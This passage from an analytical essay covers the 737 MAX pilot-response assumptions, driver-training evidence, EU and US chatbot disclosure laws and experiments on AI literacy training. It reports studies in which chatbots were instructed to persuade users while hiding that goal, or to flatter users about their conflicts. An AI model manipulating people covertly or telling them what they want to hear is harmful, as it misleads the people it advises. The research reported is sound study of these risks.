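The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, describes how Boeing had checked this assumption. Its engineers moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, and pilots responded. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the pilots got alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.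 They had to work out which of several procedures to follow first. Like the 747 pilots in the 2013 study, they knew a procedure that applied but had never practised the emergency in that form.

Boeing already had evidence that its assumption was too optimistic. FAA guidance allows for a response within four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents but never told the FAA, though it was not required to.

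The 2012 test is a good answer to some commentators who blamed the two crews or their airlines' training, although Lion Air did have a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots. If a manufacturer's test pilot needs more than ten seconds in a simulator, a rule that allows airline pilots four seconds is unrealistic in any country.

The MAX also lacked a central alerting system to help pilots decide which warning to deal with first. Every other Boeing airliner has one, but the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that adding it would be impractical and too expensive. Casner and colleagues had to disable this system on their 747 to find out how pilots coped without it.

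### Which part of the fix did the work?

The first attempt at a fix was to give pilots information while the aircraft kept flying with the same software. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and instructed pilots to use the cutoff switches and leave them off.

Four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines pilots faced the same failure. The NTSB reports they discussed the cutoff switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But by then the nose was down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, they briefly moved the stabiliser with the electric switches, which suggests they had turned the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

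The only crew known to have survived the failure was on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told them what to do. The captain reported some of the warnings after landing but did not mention the cutoff switches, so the next crew did not learn about them.

The permanent fix came in November 2020, after the MAX had been grounded for 20 months. The required changes included new flight-control software to prevent false activations and a working alert for disagreeing sensors, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that MCAS now works only if both sensors agree. The new software also limits how often MCAS can push the nose down (Aviation Today, 2020). US airlines also had to train their pilots in simulators to handle MCAS failures, according to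 the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*.

Airlines adopted the new software and the training together, so nobody can separate their effects by experiment. The accident data still strongly suggest that the software matters more. The sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the new software would have kept MCAS from activating on either flight, whatever the pilots knew. Simulator training might have saved both aircraft, but only if the crews had recognised the failure quickly among all the other warnings.

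Leeham News argues that one small mistake in the original code created most of the danger. The software treated the pilot's correction as a signal to start again, when it should have waited for the measured angle to return to normal. The analyst thinks a false activation would have caused no trouble without that mistake.

The training is still useful because a faulty sensor can still give pilots false warnings, and stabilisers can run away for reasons unrelated to MCAS. But it is now a backup, whereas the original design relied mainly on the pilots' reaction. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots must be able to handle surprises, but that manufacturers should first build aircraft without hidden traps.

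The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every warning that could accompany a failure, and to develop better methods for checking assumptions about how pilots will respond. This puts the burden of proof on the company that relies on someone else's competence. Willis similarly proposes that firms should have to demonstrate their customers' understanding.

### Driver education and graduated licensing

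New drivers have a much weaker duty to be competent than pilots do. They usually take one test as teenagers and may never take another. Many also take a driving course, and researchers have tested whether these courses prevent crashes.

*School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (2001), a Cochrane review by Roberts and Kwan, covered three randomised trials with about 18,000 teenagers. The trials gave no evidence that driver education reduced crashes. In the largest trial, in the US state of Georgia, 87% of the students offered a course got a licence, compared with 84% of the others. Driver education also helps teenagers get their licences sooner, which can put more young drivers on the road. Roberts and Kwan warned that this might slightly increase the number who crash.

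Courses for people who already have a licence do little better. The Cochrane review *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker and colleagues, 2003) covered 24 trials, nearly all American, with more than 300,000 drivers. Drivers who received the education had 0.98 times the crash risk of those who did not, with a plausible range of 0.96 to 1.01. With so many drivers, the trials would probably have detected any large benefit. However, many of the programmes were slight, and some consisted only of a letter or a leaflet.

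Graduated licensing has a better record. A new driver first drives under supervision, then alone with restrictions, such as a ban on driving late at night or with several teenage passengers, and later gets a full licence. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (2011), a Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, covered 34 studies. In the studies that measured all crashes per head of population among 16-year-olds, crashes fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, with a range of 8% to 27%. These studies compared places or periods rather than randomising drivers, but crash rates fell in every jurisdiction and for every type of crash.

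Graduated licensing combines a competence duty with substantive rules. The supervised stage gives learners more practice, while the restrictions keep them away from the most dangerous kinds of driving whether or not they understand the danger. The restrictions appear to matter a good deal. In *Graduated Licensing Laws and Fatal Crashes of Teenage Drivers* (2010), McCartt and colleagues compared American states and found that the fatal crash rate among drivers aged 15 to 17 was 21% lower where beginners could not carry any teenage passengers than where they could carry two or more.

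The driving trials give reason to doubt any rule that a course alone can satisfy, including an AI literacy rule that an employer can meet by running a course. A typical driving course teaches real skills, and its students go on to pass a driving test. But it ends before they drive alone, when nobody is there to correct them, and it doesn't stop an 18-year-old from driving a car full of friends at midnight. Pilots get better results from training partly because it continues throughout their careers, and partly because their employers and the regulator control what they may fly and when.

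Graduated licensing may also postpone some crashes instead of preventing them. In *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011), Masten, Foss and Marshall found that the stronger American programmes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds. This may be partly because some teenagers wait until 18, when the restrictions in most states no longer apply, and then start driving alone with little practice.

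## Notices that a chatbot is an AI

Lawmakers in the European Union, New York and California require companies to tell chatbot users that they are talking to a machine. Users don't have to prove any skill first, as teenagers do before driving alone, and each person decides how far to trust the chatbot.

### What the laws require

In the EU, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has, since 2 August 2026, required providers to design AI systems so that people learn they are interacting with an AI by the time the interaction begins. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice should help people make informed decisions and avoid over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong.

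The article covers chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions and robots. It also covers agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or answering emails. The Commission expects agents to disclose whom they are acting for. A customer service worker who checks and sends AI-drafted replies does not have to mention the AI.

Providers can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission's guidelines would limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot open to the general public usually doesn't, because children and people with disabilities may use it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. A second exception covers systems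 that the law authorises for criminal investigations, such as AI undercover agents.

The Act doesn't prescribe any wording. The Commission doesn't consider it enough to mention the AI only in the terms and conditions, to call the chatbot an "assistant", or to announce that "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The Commission thinks repeated reminders will probably be needed for AI companions, financial and health advice, and long conversations with people in distress. It also warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often.

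The New York and California laws cover only companion chatbots, which can maintain a relationship with a user over many conversations. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a notice telling every user that the user "is not communicating with a human", even when this is obvious. California's law, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, but has stricter rules for users the company knows are minors.

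| | EU | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Systems | Most AI systems that interact directly with people | AI companions, but not customer service or productivity tools | Companion chatbots, but not customer service bots or simple voice assistants |
| First notice | By the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors |
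| Reminders | Likely to be necessary in riskier uses | At least every three hours | At least every three hours, for known minors only |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Action by the state attorney general | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |

Frei and Sparzynski worried in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (2025) that not requiring notices when a chatbot is obviously an AI would leave out the people most at risk, since someone who has designed their own AI companion obviously knows what it is. In the EU, the Commission reads this exception narrowly, which largely addresses the concern. In California, an adult who has designed their own companion may never be entitled to a notice. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*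 (2025) suggests that companies may want to give one anyway, because the test is unclear and users can sue.

Enforcement may be uneven. The EU's AI Office supervises chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model, but national authorities supervise most others. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for these authorities, though the deadline was August 2025. In California, a user has to show that the missing notice caused an injury, which will be hard for someone who already knew they were talking to a machine.

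California has since gone further for children. In September 2026, its governor signed a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that even OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, supported the law. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), still requires companies to remind children periodically that they are talking to an AI, but it adds a substantive rule to these reminders. From July 2027, companies must also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings.

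There may be a gap before the new rules start. The law deletes the three-hour reminder for minors but does not say when the deletion takes effect, and most new California laws take effect on 1 January. If this one does, companies will have no duty to repeat the notice to minors for the first half of 2027.

### Why a prominent label had no effect

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the idea behind Article 50(1) in the week before it took effect. In the study, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot had instructions to argue for a particular position with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

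The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first saw no label. The second saw a card that showed the EU's official AI label and told them they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. The card stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the conversation repeated its message. The third group saw the same card, but it also warned them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions, including the one to hide its goal. The banners for this group also mentioned the attempt to persuade.

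Participants moved an average of 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points when the chatbot's intent and instructions were also disclosed.

A study with too few participants can miss a real difference. To guard against this, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat the label as practically useless only if they could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. They estimated the effect at 0.06 points, with a plausible range from about −2 to +2. That range is well within the limit, so the label met their criterion for being practically useless.

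Participants had not overlooked the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it only in its basic form remembered it afterwards. It just told them nothing new. In every group, 98% to 99% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one. Suppose that 2% of the unlabelled group really did believe they were talking to a person, and that a label would have made those people completely immune to persuasion. The average shift would have fallen by only a quarter of a point:

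0.02 × 12.6 ≈ 0.25

In the earlier invented example, most borrowers never got as far as understanding the lender's notice. Here almost everyone noticed and understood the message, but they would have known the chatbot was an AI without it.

The disclosure of intent gave people a reason to be on their guard. They looked harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt about five points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, though they were not significantly angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. This could make the disclosure dynamic in Craswell's sense, because a campaign that loses goodwill by revealing such instructions has a reason to change them. The change would also protect people who ignore the notice. But the experiment did not involve real campaigns, so it cannot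 show whether they would respond this way.

The 6.3 points may be an optimistic estimate for real use. Participants could not click past the card for ten seconds, and people who see such notices every day may stop paying attention. The experiment also used one chatbot with one style of persuasion, on issues that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose because people were fairly easy to persuade about them. But real users who read the disclosure could refuse to talk to the chatbot at all, while participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation.

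It is also unclear which part of the disclosure worked, because participants learned the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal all at once. Learning about that instruction might be enough to make anyone suspicious, in which case a notice about an openly persuasive chatbot would have less effect.

Participants whose opinions changed less did not necessarily make better decisions. If the chatbot's facts were accurate, some may have been wrong to discount them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that when a government uses a chatbot to inform the public, an honest disclosure could make people think worse of the government. Still, the result shows that people rely on a chatbot differently when they know what it is meant to do, which is what the EU says its notice is for.

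### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Many people ask chatbots for personal advice. The greater danger there is that the chatbot tells people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, rather than that someone has given it a hidden goal. Earlier experiments found that a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a quarrel, but people tended to prefer it to one that disagreed with them.

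*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning could help. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life, such as a dispute over excluding someone, with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. A quarter saw no warning, and the rest saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The mildest read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

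The table gives effect sizes relative to showing no banner. For the first two outcomes and the belief in being right, a negative number means the warning worked as intended. For the intention to repair the conflict, a positive number means it worked.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No significant effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
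| Likelihood of using it again | No significant effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The mildest banner again had no detectable effect on any measure. Both explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But they did not reliably change people's minds about the conflict, since none of the effects in the last two rows is statistically significant.

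Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects how people judge the chatbot when they stop to think about it, while flattery works by making them feel understood. Neither explicit warning made participants feel less understood, validated or cared for. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it flatters them.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The strongest warning reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, nearly as much as the significant drop of 0.11 in how objective the chatbot seemed. The plausible range for that 0.09 runs from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth finding, so a small but useful effect is still possible. The evidence on repairing the conflict is firmer, since it rules out an improvement of 0.15 from the strongest warning.

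Everyone in the experiment also talked to the same flattering chatbot. Because no comparison group talked to a more honest one, nobody can tell how much the flattery influenced these participants, and therefore how much influence a warning could have removed.

### Could reminders make lonely people feel worse?

Both experiments involved a single short conversation, but New York's three-hour reminders reach people who may have talked to the same AI companion every day for months. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding such people could hurt them. They drew on existing research but did not run a trial of reminders.

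They first argue that the reminders are unlikely to prevent attachment. *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, a summary from Laestadius's university, UW-Milwaukee, explains that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions are not human and form strong attachments anyway. This fits what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found about a very different kind of conversation.

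Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they are talking to an AI could deepen their attachment to it. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them at school. People tend to feel closer to those they confide in, so a reminder that no human is listening might encourage the dependence that lawmakers want to prevent.

A reminder might also cause distress. People who get comfort from a chatbot can be sad that it is not a person, and those who have nobody else may feel even more alone when reminded. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They base this concern partly on individual deaths, which cannot show what effect a reminder would have had. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo discussed two teenage chatbot users who had died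 after writing repeatedly about "shifting" to another reality, an idea from an online community. Campos-Castillo acknowledged that it is unclear whether interest in such communities led to risky chatbot use, or whether outside stress and mental health struggles led to both the chatbot use and the wish to shift.

These risks are plausible, but no trial has measured how common they are. The basic banner in the sycophancy experiment did not make people feel significantly less understood or cared for, which is mildly reassuring. But the experiment did not single out the people this argument is about, who are isolated or have a long attachment to a chatbot.

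The wording of a reminder could matter a good deal. Campos-Castillo told Higley that New York also requires companies to say the companion cannot feel human emotion, but the enacted section requires them to say only that the user is not communicating with a human. Frei and Sparzynski want notices to include the harsher statement about emotion, because people tend to attribute feelings to a machine even when they know it is one.

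There is a similar disagreement about when reminders should appear. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting them to emotional or intimate conversations, where dependence is most likely to develop. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think those may be the worst moments to interrupt, and that a reminder would do less harm in a calmer conversation. A fixed three-hour timer reflects neither view. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would also never get the three-hour reminder, but would still get New York's notice at the start of each day's conversation.

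### When people don't know they are talking to an AI

The experiments tested labels where they could add the least information, because participants had opened a chat window and received long, polished answers almost at once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results do not show whether labels help in social media feeds, where people may have no idea who or what produced a post. In the EU, other parts of Article 50 cover much of that content. Someone who receives an email from an AI agent, or a phone call in a convincing human voice, may be equally unsure. The Commission notes that people who know chatbots exist may not recognise one.

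A label gives these people new information, but it still may not make them harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite one study in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and another in which a conversation was about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was human or an AI. A label may instead help people decide how to deal with a chatbot, though neither study measured this. For example, a person who finds out that a sympathetic new friend online is a bot might decide not to send it money, and a customer who knows that a complaints line is automated can ask for a human.

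Some people defend any disclosure by appealing to the right to know. That argument is stronger for the first notice than for the tenth, because a person who already knows the chatbot is an AI gains little from being told again.

A rule requiring labels is also easy to enforce. An inspector can open a chatbot and check whether the notice appears, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a user suffered harm. Enforcing a ban on manipulative chatbots would take much more evidence. Easy enforcement matters only if the notice is worth having, which it probably is for callers, agents and social media bots that pass as human.

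### What a notice has to add

A notice can change how people rely on a chatbot only if they learn something new from it about the conversation they are having. The most promising thing to disclose is what the chatbot is meant to get them to do, and for whom. The disclosure of intent gave people this information, much as the payday lender's envelope corrected borrowers' mistake about the cost of the loan while they could still act on it.

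New information is not always enough to make a notice work, since the flattery warnings contained some too. The difference may be that someone told that a chatbot is there to sell them a policy can discount its arguments and go back to their earlier opinion, while someone told that it "may" be flattering them still doesn't know whether it is doing so now, or what an honest adviser would have said. No experiment has compared the two kinds of notice directly, and the notices described here differed in many other ways.

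Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that lawmakers borrow from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require ads to name their sponsor and explain how any personal data was used to target people. A similar notice for persuasive chatbots would state the chatbot's goal and main instructions. The notice would have to be binding and open to audit, because a company could otherwise mislead people about its chatbot's purpose.

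Such a notice would do less about sycophancy, because sycophancy can arise from how a company trains its model, even when there is no instruction for a notice to quote. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend improving the model's behaviour, for example by having it ask questions or offer other points of view before it takes the user's side. From July 2027, California will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from flattering children excessively.

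## The duty to build AI literacy among staff

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems and deployers (the organisations that use them) to build AI literacy among their staff and anyone else who runs the systems for them, such as contractors. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

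The EU weakened this duty on 27 July 2026, six days before national authorities gained the power to enforce it.

### From "ensure" to "support"

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the two versions of Article 4 side by side.

| | From 2 February 2025 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
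| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", with no further definition | No specific level for any individual |
| What they must take into account | Staff's knowledge and experience, how they will use the AI, and whom it will affect | The same |
| Help from public bodies | Not mentioned in the article | The Commission must publish practical examples, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives |

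The new wording came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed removing the duty on organisations. The Commission and the member states would only have had to encourage AI literacy. According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, the proposal aimed to reduce administrative work while keeping the Act's risk management duties.

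The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed keeping the duty but changing it to a duty to "support" AI literacy. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had accepted the change by May. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a draft that replaced "ensure" with "support" and ruled out guaranteeing any level of literacy for individuals. Parliament adopted the package on 16 June and the Council endorsed it on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the final text follows Parliament's version almost word for word.

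Lawyers call a duty like this an obligation of means, because it requires reasonable steps towards a result but not the result itself. A surgeon, for example, has to operate with care but does not have to cure the patient. The original Article 4 was already close to an obligation of means because it required only an organisation's best efforts, although it did specify a result those efforts had to aim for.

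Suppose a recruitment firm shows its staff a 20-minute video about AI, and half of them still believe that a chatbot looks up every answer in a database. Under the old wording, an inspector could have argued that the firm had not done its best to bring these employees to a sufficient level of AI literacy. The firm can now reply that the video supported the development of their literacy, and that it never had to guarantee what any of them would learn. The inspector can still object that the video was unsuitable for people who choose between job applicants, since the firm has to consider how its staff use AI and whom it affects.

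### No test and no set fine

Even the stronger version did not require anyone to check what staff had learned. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the original text, said employers did not have to measure employees' knowledge or issue certificates, and could instead keep an internal record of training. But it also said that employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should know that it can make things up, and that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

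The German regulator takes a similar view of the current text. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* says that firms need no standard course, outside certificate or AI officer, and that authorities will not routinely review training plans in advance. It recommends that firms record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who received it, and that they regularly check whether it met its aims.

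The European Commission has collected more than 40 training programmes that employers can use as models. But its *AI talent, skills and literacy* warns that copying one does not guarantee compliance, and that it has not evaluated any of them. The Commission checks only that the descriptions are transparent and reliable, so a firm that adopts one of the programmes can't assume that it works.

Article 4 is thus an education rule. It is less demanding than a driving course that ends in a test, or the rule that an airline must show each pilot can fly the aircraft, because an employer has to show only that it took suitable steps to teach its staff.

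Penalties are uncertain too. Cabral (2025), a legal researcher at the University of Minho, points out that the Act lists fines for many breaches but none for breaching Article 4. This was still true after the revision, according to MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026), a vendor's blog post. National authorities have other enforcement powers, and member states can create their own penalties, although Cabral warns that these may differ between countries. Someone harmed by an AI system could also sue, but would have to prove that better training would have prevented the harm.

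The duty is therefore likely to matter most after something goes wrong. The Commission expects penalties to be more likely if poor training led to an incident. The Bundesnetzagentur says that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it causes harm. This gives firms a reason to keep good records and perhaps to train people well, though they could do the first without the second.

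It is also unclear which AI systems the duty covers. Cabral argues that it covers only systems the Act otherwise regulates, because the definition of AI literacy refers to people's rights and obligations under the Act. The Bundesnetzagentur applies it to AI systems generally, whatever the organisation's size or sector. The dispute makes little difference to chatbots, which the Act regulates anyway. Even on Cabral's reading, a firm would have to review all its AI systems to find out which ones the duty covers.

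### What a few minutes of training can do

Experiments on AI literacy have tested training lasting from a few minutes to 20 hours. They show what training can do, but none studied a programme that an employer had set up to comply with Article 4, so they are not evidence of what firms are doing.

The shortest training was a text that students read in about four minutes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to two groups. One group read about how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. The other read only a brief introduction. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles, each shown with ChatGPT's answer. Half of these answers were wrong.

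The students adopted the wrong answers 52.1% of the time. The rate was 48.7% among those who had read the full text and 55.9% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But students who had read the full text ignored 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group. Since half the answers were right and half were wrong, the share of good decisions about whether to trust ChatGPT was:

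With the full text: (51.3% + 63.2%) / 2 ≈ 57%

With the introduction only: (44.1% + 80.9%) / 2 ≈ 63%

The text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without helping them tell its good answers from its bad ones. Thinking for longer before deciding did not help much either, because students who did so adopted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones.

The study is too small to prove that the text had no effect on over-reliance. Its results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The researchers also left out five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the text. That is reasonable in an experiment on the effect of reading, but an employer who emails a similar text to staff has to count the people who skim it.

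Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance (rejecting correct AI advice). They also cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, who reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performed worse on data unlike the data it had learned from. The warning may have worked because it told people when to be careful. A student who knows only that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes still has to guess which of the eight answers are wrong.

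A 15-minute game helped people resist a persuasive chatbot. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 141 American adults played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated sample answers, and chose the replies that would earn the highest reward. Some of the examples showed how a model learns to persuade people. Another 133 adults watched a video about the history of AI instead. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no particular cause, or book a hotel it was promoting.

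People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is a smaller drop than it sounds. When the chatbot asked for money without a cause, it persuaded 32.4% of the people who had watched the video. If the game reduced the odds by 42% in this scenario too, the share would fall to about 22%:

0.58 × (0.324 / 0.676) ≈ 0.28, and 0.28 / 1.28 ≈ 0.22

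That would still be a useful reduction, but the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a cut of about 65% in the odds. Participants also knew they would not pay real money, and they met the chatbot soon after the training, before they had time to forget what they had learned.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game also lowered persuasion in the charity scenario, so it may have made people harder to persuade in general. Players may still have distinguished the charity from the chatbot with no cause. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more on average to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot ($43 against $61). These averages leave out everyone who refused, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

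### Two hours of practice

Pupils in a French middle school had longer training and more practice. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, report on 116 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, who solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. After the explanation, the pupils predicted whether a question would get a good answer, tried it out, judged the reply and improved the question. The practice questions were not about the science problems they later solved.

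For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important details and were likely to produce a vague or incomplete answer, but the pupils didn't know this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a poor question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

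Pupils who attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. They accepted the good questions about as often as the other pupils did, so they had not just become suspicious of everything. This is better than the result in Estonia, where students rejected more good advice.

Pupils were not assigned to the groups at random. The school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so those classes may have been better at science from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been weaker or less interested. These problems matter most for the final scores, where the gap was only about one point. They are less likely to explain the large difference in follow-up questions, since the workshop taught pupils to ask them.

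Practice may matter more than the length of training. The two-hour workshop worked and the four-minute Estonian text did not, but the workshop also had pupils practise on a real chatbot and discuss its mistakes. The 15-minute game was interactive too. However, nobody has directly compared the effects of practice and length, and each experiment measured something different.

Most of this would not have shown up in surveys of how much people think they know. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own learning did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they scored. In the American study, people who played the game rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, but these ratings did not predict who resisted the chatbot. An employer who asks staff after a course whether they feel more confident will learn little about whether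 they will catch a mistake.

Nobody knows how long any of these effects last, but gains in knowledge from financial education shrink over time. The pupils took their test after two days, whereas an employee may come across a serious AI error months after a course.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The most relevant evidence for employers comes from doctors in Pakistan, who had far more training and were doing a task close to their real work. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

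Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got error-free recommendations. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Three other doctors, who did not know which group each answer came from, marked the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

Doctors' average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20 points. The share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was correct fell by 18 points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the errors did not affect the other three, accuracy on the flawed cases probably fell by about 28 points, twice the overall average.

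So 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. But the trial cannot show that the training did nothing, because every doctor in it had taken the course. To measure how far training protects doctors, researchers would also have to give good and flawed advice to doctors without any training:

protection from training = drop among untrained doctors − drop among trained doctors

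The errors lowered trained doctors' scores by 14 points, but the trial didn't measure how much the same errors would have lowered untrained doctors' scores. The course would have prevented 11 points of harm if untrained doctors had lost 25 points, and none if they had lost 14.

The 14-point difference may also overstate how much the flawed recommendations misled doctors, because the comparison group received correct advice. Even a doctor who spotted every error would have had to solve the three cases with flawed recommendations without help, and might have scored lower for that reason alone.

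The same team's other trial suggests that this help improves diagnosis considerably. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors with training in AI diagnosed up to six cases each. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources such as reference works. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points, and both groups took about the same time per case.

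That gain is almost the same size as the estimated loss of 28 points on each flawed case. If the cases in the two trials were similar, doctors with flawed advice did about as badly as they would have with no AI, and the loss of good advice could account for most of the drop. The trials' abstracts do not establish that the cases were similar, but the possibility makes the first trial weaker evidence of automation bias than its title implies.

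The second trial also lacked an untrained group. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the nearest comparison, a 2024 trial of 50 doctors.

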